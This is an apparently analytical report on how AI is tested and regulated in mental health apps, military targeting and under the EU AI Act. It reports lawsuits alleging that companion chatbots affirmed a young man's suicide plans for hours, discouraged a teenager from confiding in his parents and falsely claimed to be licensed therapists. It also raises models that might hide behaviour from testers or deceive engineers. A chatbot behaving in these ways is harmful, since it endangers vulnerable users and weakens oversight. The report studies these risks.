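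Four of the five researchers worked for Slingshot, which has an obvious interest in this result. Only 393 of the 7,415 people they invited responded, and those who did had used Ash far more than the rest, so the percentages may be well off for users in general. Still, people who lose a free chatbot will plausibly try another free one before they pay for a therapist. The survey gives modest support to the claim that strict rules push activity towards less regulated products, in this case through users switching products without any relabelling.

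Some companies deliberately avoid the FDA. Darcy planned to, and National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that many AI manufacturers try to, though it gives no count. They position their products as general wellness or as decision support that falls outside the device rules. But the boundary is also unclear. The FDA has not said when a chatbot stops being low risk, and within six months of warning Whoop, it adopted a position close to the company's own. Slingshot's months of talks before its withdrawal are also hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid regulators.

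On balance, the evidence shows companies choosing their words to stay on the unregulated side of a vague boundary, a practice American law largely allows. It does not show that they commonly disguise products they know to be medical devices. None of these cases provides better evidence of that, such as internal documents or a treatment app that failed review and was then released unchanged as a wellness product.

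### What trials show about safety and benefit

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Nicholas Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that his team's early models, trained on support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The team then had experts write the training conversations by hand. *The Digital Mirror* describes the randomised trial of the resulting chatbot as a month of treatment for 210 patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who had not used the chatbot, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*.

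The 51% reduction that Reason's article cites would include some recovery that patients would have made anyway, so the comparison group matters. But that group got no chatbot, so the comparison can't separate the effect of good therapy from that of regular attention. Staff also read every message and stepped in when necessary, so the trial tested Therabot with human supervision, which wellness apps don't have to provide. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if all 210 patients had used Therabot and none had come to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could have been as high as about 1.4%.

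Slingshot's evidence for Ash is weaker. In a ten-week study, 72% of users reported feeling less lonely, but the company's published trials had no comparison group. Lonely people who download an app may be at a low point from which many would recover without it.

A large British trial found that a chatbot's medical knowledge may not help its users much. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults to assess medical scenarios as if they were facing them at home. Doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

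| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's suggestions in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Most of the accuracy was lost in the conversations between participants and chatbots. In 16 of 30 sampled exchanges, the participant's first message left out important information. Only 34% of the conditions the models named were correct. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants included one in their answer. Two people used very similar words to describe symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

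The control group's odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do, and most people in both chose wrongly.

All three models are now several generations old, so these percentages are probably out of date, and a newer model may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues' finding about test methods is likely to last longer. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. HealthBench grades a model's answers, so a good score can't show what users will do with them.

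Newer tests of mental health conversations have had mixed results. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with eight experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On objective measures of clinical competence, trainees beat the strongest medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and experts beat it by 37. Yet the best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and for suitable treatment. Users can easily notice a chatbot's warmth but are unlikely to notice a missed diagnosis. Earlier research discussed in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework* found that widely used models responded inappropriately to about one in five sensitive prompts, and did worst on delusions.

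Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI, the mental wellness chatbot he founded, because he decided the danger was too great, although no regulator had told him to. He said AI becomes dangerous when someone in crisis reaches out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025).

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered what evidence a chatbot should need before it could be sold as a treatment. The agency described a hypothetical therapy app for adults with major depression, then asked the committee about versions that were riskier or meant for younger users.

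| Version of the app | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults | Clinician oversight at first; trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list; a count of the crises the app missed |
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Mild cases only; a check on the diagnosis; evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Extensive randomised trials; close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; a way to stop and hand over to a human |
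| Over the counter, for several mood conditions | A very high bar, with long-term research first |
| For patients aged 21 or under | Large trials in that age group and continuous clinician oversight |

Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reported that panel members at times did not know what to say, especially about children. Panel member John Torous, a psychiatrist, wanted regulators to assume the worst outcomes and require proof that each chatbot avoids them. Ray Dorsey, also on the panel, asked for years of safety data on thousands of people before any chatbot is sold over the counter. Data on that scale could reveal rare harms that a trial as small as Therabot's would miss.

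The committee's chair had said at the start that the meeting would not cover broadly available AI tools. Jessica Jackson, a member from the charity Mental Health America, said the over-the-counter version sounded more like a wellness app than a therapy device, and that the FDA would have to define therapy. The advisers were in effect setting very strict requirements for a product similar to those anyone could already download. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the American Psychological Association asked the FDA to update its rules on the difference between a product's stated purpose and its actual use.

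None of the AI devices on the FDA's list by September 2026 used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app company. In its August discussion paper, the FDA proposed to rank generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. An autonomous therapy app would rank near the top, but only if it counts as a device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported both scales and asked the FDA not to apply them to software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. If the FDA raises its requirements for treatment apps and leaves the wellness exemption unchanged, companies will have more reason to choose the wellness label.

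### Companion chatbots and the deaths of young users

A companion chatbot makes no health claim, so the question of its intended use rarely arises. Its users may still be in as much danger as patients. As Steptoe notes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. A safeguard that detected 99% of them would still miss more than 10,000 a week.

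In the United States, much of the pressure on these companies has come from bereaved families. Coder lists four of the main lawsuits and their status in 2026.

| Person who died | Company sued | Filed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character Technologies | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026 |
| Adam Raine, 16 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Ongoing |
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character Technologies | September 2025 | Ongoing |
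| Zane Shamblin, 24 | OpenAI | November 2025 | Ongoing |

The families allege that the chatbots behaved harmfully, as well as failing to spot danger. Setzer's family said the chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with a child and claimed to be a licensed therapist. Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Shamblin's family alleges that it affirmed what he said for more than four hours as he described his plans. If the allegations are true, the tendency to agree with users, which would be a nuisance in a bank's chatbot, contributed to deaths.

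Courts have not yet decided who is responsible when chatbots harm users. Character.AI and Google settled the Setzer case, so there was no verdict on whether the chatbot was defective. About a dozen cases over ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental health harms are now before a single court in San Francisco. Coder suggests that a company may face limited liability if it never marketed its general-purpose model as a clinical tool. If judges agree, the way a company describes its product would help protect it from lawsuits as well as from FDA regulation.

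Government action has mostly followed the lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered seven companies whose chatbots act as companions to explain how they test for harm before and after release, but the orders do not require them to test. Illinois banned therapy provided by AI in August 2025, and Rhode Island did the same in June 2026. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number.

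The bans are strict, but they again depend on how a company labels its product, and it can say that it offers companionship or wellbeing instead of therapy. An Associated Press article in Fortune (2025) reported that developers, policymakers and mental health advocates all found the state laws too patchy to protect users. Pennsylvania's approach is harder to avoid by changing an advertisement, because its case depends on what the chatbots told people. But it would not cover a chatbot that gave the same bad advice without claiming to have a licence.

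California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, specifically regulates companion chatbots. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must keep and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue.

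In December 2025 President Trump authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers onerous. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 asked Congress to override many such laws but let states keep enforcing their general child protection laws. It also asked Congress to require AI services likely to be used by minors to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. The framework creates no duties by itself.

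None of these measures requires a company to show an outside examiner, before release, that its chatbot is safe. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* argues that companies should have to do this, because public chatbots affect people's lives enough to need the kind of scientific evaluation that medical devices get. The lawsuits may lead companies to test more, since test records could help their defence, but they could also discourage companies from looking for faults that might later come up in court.

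California's rule on suicide protocols comes closest to a safety standard, but a company could publish a sensible protocol without measuring how often its chatbot follows it. To measure that, testers would have to hold conversations lasting hours, like the one described in the Shamblin lawsuit, and not just ask single questions.

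## Military AI and the testing of weapons and general-purpose models

Armed forces have no outside regulator to satisfy before they use AI. The Pentagon writes the rules for testing its own weapons, runs or commissions the tests, and decides when to allow exceptions. It has a strong reason to test anyway, since a weapon that fails can kill the troops who rely on it.

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its revision, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept most of the original policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited it with adding design and review requirements but criticized it for leaving key terms ambiguous. The revision can stay in force for up to ten years, and the Pentagon was still publishing the same text in May 2025.

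### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or its operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by its operator. It still counts as autonomous if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

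Both kinds of weapon need testing. Only some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, as these examples show.

| Example | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks four tanks an operator has picked out | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| The same drone, told to find and attack any tank of that model | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | Autonomous weapon defending a crewed ship | No |
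| A device that finds and jams enemy radar by itself | Autonomous, but non-lethal and aimed at equipment | No |
| Software that breaks into enemy networks by itself | Outside the directive | No |

General-purpose models are already very good at finding flaws in software. The Pentagon could give one of them wide freedom to attack networks without applying any part of Directive 3000.09, although other military rules would still apply.

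### Tests and senior approval

The armed service that wants the weapon must first check that the hardware and software work as designed. It must then test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After later software changes, they must test again that the safety features still work.

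These demanding tests include a hostile opponent, unlike the FDA's comparisons on archived scans. But the directive sets no pass mark. It calls for "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims.

For weapons that need senior review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the project before formal development begins. They check that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also be able to keep an attack within the intended time and area, and to stop the attack or request input from the operator if it can't.

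Before troops receive the weapon, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. This time they look at test results, operator training, a full legal review, and whether operators can easily switch the weapon off. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's data and surroundings. If the algorithms, mission or targets change substantially, the approvals must start again.

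In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American policy does not require a "human in the loop" for every attack, although people often say it does. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders can exercise when they decide where and when to switch a weapon on.

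The Pentagon seems to have used the senior review very little. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon met the conditions in the first seven years, or officials had waived the review for those that did.

### Software that only proposes targets

Maven, made by the software company Palantir, helps American officers find and choose targets. Software like this can avoid senior review in two ways.

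If the software is part of a weapon, the weapon can count as semi-autonomous, in which case it needs testing but no senior review. The definition explicitly allows such a weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank the ones selected, as long as the operator decides which to attack. If the software is not part of a weapon, the directive does not apply to it. For example, an officer at headquarters might read a list of proposed targets on a screen and send coordinates to a separate missile crew. The missile would not need senior review either, because it would fly to a place that a person had chosen.

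The directive therefore relies on the officer to catch the software's mistakes. That is reasonable if the officer has time to check each proposal and has information from outside the software to check it against. Otherwise, the officer's approval adds little, especially given automation bias.

### Who tests military AI

The armed services do much of the testing themselves. The Pentagon's research chief oversees tests during development, and its AI office issues guidance on testing AI. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans for major weapons programmes and judges whether the weapons meet those standards. The Director's office is the closest to an independent inspector, because it does not answer to the officials who develop and buy the weapons.

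In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive). He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, but the office kept its duties under Directive 3000.09.

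General-purpose models go through a different process. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon vetted Anthropic's Claude. Before approving each new version, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies ran security tests and their own evaluations. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations.

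In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth required all Pentagon contracts for AI services, including such models, to permit "any lawful use". Under one of the Pentagon's own ethical principles, which the 2023 directive repeats, its AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. Officials can still define and test each use under the new contracts, but the contracts don't require them to.

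### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers would have worked at the same time, and planners may have prepared some targets before the war, so this figure does not measure how long anyone spent on each. But if a proper check takes two analysts two hours, checking 1,000 targets would take 4,000 hours of work, or 500 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. Even if 99% of the proposed targets were correct, those analysts would still have ten mistakes to find.

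On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Press reports say the strike killed about 120 children or slightly more.

The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March but has published no explanation. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress had asked for the investigation's findings that month. The Pentagon had still not released them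 by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

Public information about the cause therefore comes from the press. In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises Bloomberg's main findings. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline overstates AI's role, since the officials named it as only one of four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

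Accounts of who or what was responsible for the strike differ. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this was his opinion and not evidence from the inquiry.

Palantir, Petraeus and Bloomberg's sources could all be right. If an old record listed the site as military, Maven could have worked as designed and still recommended the school as a target, and an officer could then have approved the strike. Testing how well the software recognises buildings would not have caught the error, because it would have been in the data. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of changes in a weapon's data, but as a condition of senior review, which software like Maven can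 avoid.

Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. He said a human makes the final decision. His uncertainty is plausible, because the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. If Claude contributed to the mistake, Anthropic may be unable to find out and correct it in later models.

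### Anthropic's two limits

By then Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public version. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

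These limits existed only in the contract. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity. Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The company had no technical way to enforce its terms, or to change a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also believed, based on its own testing, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

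The Pentagon objected to a private company having a say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call for permission when they needed an exception. He was also alarmed that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic told the Pentagon it had no objection to that use. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war.

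In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) sided with the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This argument is serious because a commander can't plan a mission that depends on software whose maker might decide that the mission breaks the contract.

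On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or invoke an emergency law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, the day before the war began, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace it.

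### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. The courts disagreed.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | An older law on military purchasing | A broader law of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
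| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She noted that the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael had written to Amodei, "we are very close here". According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. But she accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

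In Washington, the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that intentions made no difference under the 2018 law. Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but its training shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same treatment.

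According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The Washington designation remains in force for now.

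### How far a military buyer can change safeguards

The Pentagon got a version of Claude with less monitoring and looser terms, then persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its remaining limits. Anthropic kept the last two, even though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the others had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the time of the break. One company's refusal may therefore affect which model the military uses more than how the military uses AI.

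The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove the two limits on Claude's use. This would have left the model unchanged but allowed uses for which Anthropic considered it unfit. The Pentagon treated the limits as a threat to national security, whereas the FDA treats such a limit as part of a medical device's intended use and holds the company to it.

In this dispute the Pentagon used its bargaining power to remove limits, but a large military buyer could also use that power to strengthen safeguards. It could refuse to buy a model unless the developer shared its safety tests, or require a minimum level of reliability. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's research chief must already oversee work on minimum reliability thresholds for autonomy in weapons.

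The case also raised doubts about what any customer can learn from testing. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If the Pentagon's own tests can't reliably detect hidden behaviour in Claude, they can't reliably detect it in Claude's replacements either, and a bank or hospital has even less chance of finding it.

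### Secrecy and slow buying in Britain

Better evidence about demand for testing within defence comes from Britain. For the study that techUK summarised, Karner, Knack and colleagues held 15 interviews in 2025 with officials and suppliers in defence, national security and policing. Interviewees wanted AI that outperforms an opponent's, feared the consequences of errors, had policies to follow and needed to check suppliers' claims. They turned to outside testers mainly because they lacked skills and staff, or wanted an independent view.

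The intelligence agencies were ahead of the armed forces. They adopted AI early, when few outside firms offered to test it, so they built their own teams and still do most testing themselves. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in how defence checks technology in general, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than delivery.

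Secrecy reduces both the demand for outside testing and the supply of it. An organisation that can't describe a classified system can't easily ask outside firms to test it, and few testers are allowed to see the data. One interviewee from policing described turning to the same handful of vetted companies, which makes it harder for new testing firms to enter the market. Slow procurement makes this worse, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time an outside tester has a contract. Government organisations also fail to share information with each other, so some don't know how others have tested similar systems.

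To improve matters, the Ministry of Defence has appointed senior officers for responsible AI and set up an "AI Model Arena", in which suppliers compete to show how their models perform on military tasks. One interviewee wanted the government to set the standards, contractors to test against them, and the government or another outsider to check the results. This would resemble regulation in other sectors, except that the government would be both customer and regulator.

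### How strict defence is

On paper, American rules for autonomous weapons that choose their own human targets are stricter than any rules banks face. They require realistic trials and two rounds of approval by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. But these rules cover a small share of military AI, and the public can rarely check whether the Pentagon follows them. Software that proposes targets can contribute to just as many deaths but gets much less formal review. No outside authority can block a military system the way the FDA can block a medical device, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses.

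Defence therefore fits poorly with the theory that testing follows regulators' legal powers. High stakes, trained staff and the buyer's interest in weapons that work explain more of the testing in this sector. These factors do less to protect civilians in other countries, who do not buy the weapons and have no say in how much testing is enough.

Most military test results stay secret. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, also helps assess frontier models. Methods are easier to share. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has published Bailo, its software for storing models and their documentation, for anyone to use. The National Physical Laboratory tested the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition for British police, and its report is public. A hospital could copy either approach but still wouldn't know what the Pentagon found when testing the same model.

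## The EU AI Act and its separate duties for uses and for models

The European Union regulates AI in most civilian sectors through one law, the AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, companies have duties when they build or use AI for certain purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties for the model, whatever their customers do with it.

The Act calls the company responsible for a system or model its provider. According to the definition quoted by RTR, Austria's telecoms and media regulator, a provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A start-up can be the provider of a chatbot while another company is the provider of the model inside it. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, according to *AI Act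 Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### How a use becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI systems that are products under certain EU safety laws, or safety components of such products, if those laws require an outside assessment before sale. Software that reads medical scans will normally qualify, because the medical device rules are among those laws. The second route is a list of uses. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples including scoring exams, sorting job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

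A use that is not on the list does not count as high-risk, however much damage it could do. The bank's refund agent described earlier is probably not on it, although an examiner following the OCC's framework would pay attention to the agent because it can move money. A list is easier for companies to apply than the OCC's factors, but lawmakers have to anticipate the dangerous uses.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must identify and reduce its risks, check that the training and test data are suitable, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make sure people can oversee the system. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. For the X-ray software discussed earlier, "accuracy" could mean the share of cancers it finds or the share of its alarms that are right.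 Technical standards are supposed to settle such details for each kind of system.

The scan reader will usually need approval from a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess products. Providers of systems on the list of uses mostly assess their own. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the digital omnibus, amended the Act in July and notes that notified bodies currently have a role on that list only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. A company that sells loan-scoring software can therefore test it, write the file and declare that it complies before any outsider examines it.

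Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it poses a risk (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). A bank that scores borrowers with AI must also assess how the system could affect their fundamental rights.

### Declaring that a listed use is not high-risk

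A provider can decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions, shown here with invented examples from lending.

| Condition | Possible example at a bank |
|---|---|
| It does a narrow procedural task | Copying income figures from payslips into a form |
| It improves work that a person has already finished | Rewording a loan officer's decision letter |
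| It looks for patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper review | Flagging a branch that has started to refuse more applicants |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating the documents in an application |

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates them using personal data. A loan-scoring system does this, so its provider can't use the exception.

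The doubtful cases are tools used alongside the credit score. Suppose a language model summarises each application for a loan officer, and its provider describes this as preparatory work. A summary that opens with a missed payment from four years ago could determine the officer's decision. The provider is the first to judge whether such a summary materially influences the decision, and it avoids a good deal of work if it concludes that the summary does not.

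A provider that uses the exception must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show its reasons to a national authority on request. The omnibus kept the registration but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons, so a journalist can see that a company has used the exception but not why.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026, but it was still consulting on a draft in June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The final version will not be binding. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority on interpretation, as the newsletter datalawgy notes in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

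### Duties that come with the model

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties are lighter for open-source models. The duties are mostly paperwork, though some of the documentation would be useful to a bank's validators.

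Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties. The European Commission describes these as the most advanced models at a given time and others with an equivalent impact, so they are roughly the same as frontier models. Their developers must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. None of the American bank guidance, the FDA's device rules or the British regime for critical suppliers requires a developer to do this.

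The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold.

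A model doesn't suddenly become dangerous when five trillion more tokens of training take it over the compute threshold. The threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure before anyone has agreed on how to measure danger, but it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, matching a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would take only about 3.3 × 10^24 two years later, and the presumption of systemic risk would not apply to the newer model. The Commission can still designate a model that falls below the threshold. A developer whose model is above it can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

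Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission presents the code as comparable to an official technical standard. But following an official standard gives a developer a legal presumption of compliance, which the code does not provide. The Commission had not yet asked for standards on models. Developers that don't follow the code must show in some other way that they meet their duties.

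The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has access to models only with the developer's consent.

### Models first, most high-risk uses later

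The omnibus changed the timetable considerably. This is how it stands in December 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
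| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality. National authorities were also slow to set themselves up.

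The Act's duties for model developers took effect 28 months before those for suppliers of loan-scoring software will, and three years before those for makers of medical devices. Regulation therefore does not always reach sectors first. Developers do not necessarily face more testing than device makers now, because EU medical device law already required outside assessments. Banks also already had supervisors.

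The Act's rules for models went ahead with a code of practice while its rules for AI used in lending waited for standards. This order also doesn't fit well with the idea that lawmakers regulate first where harm is easy to measure, because a bank can count defaults but nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model might deceive its engineers. I suspect the model rules were easier to finish because they were vaguer.

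Systems already in use get even more time. If a company has sold even one copy of a scoring tool before the duties start, it can keep selling the same version without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Other providers have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if it has a fault.

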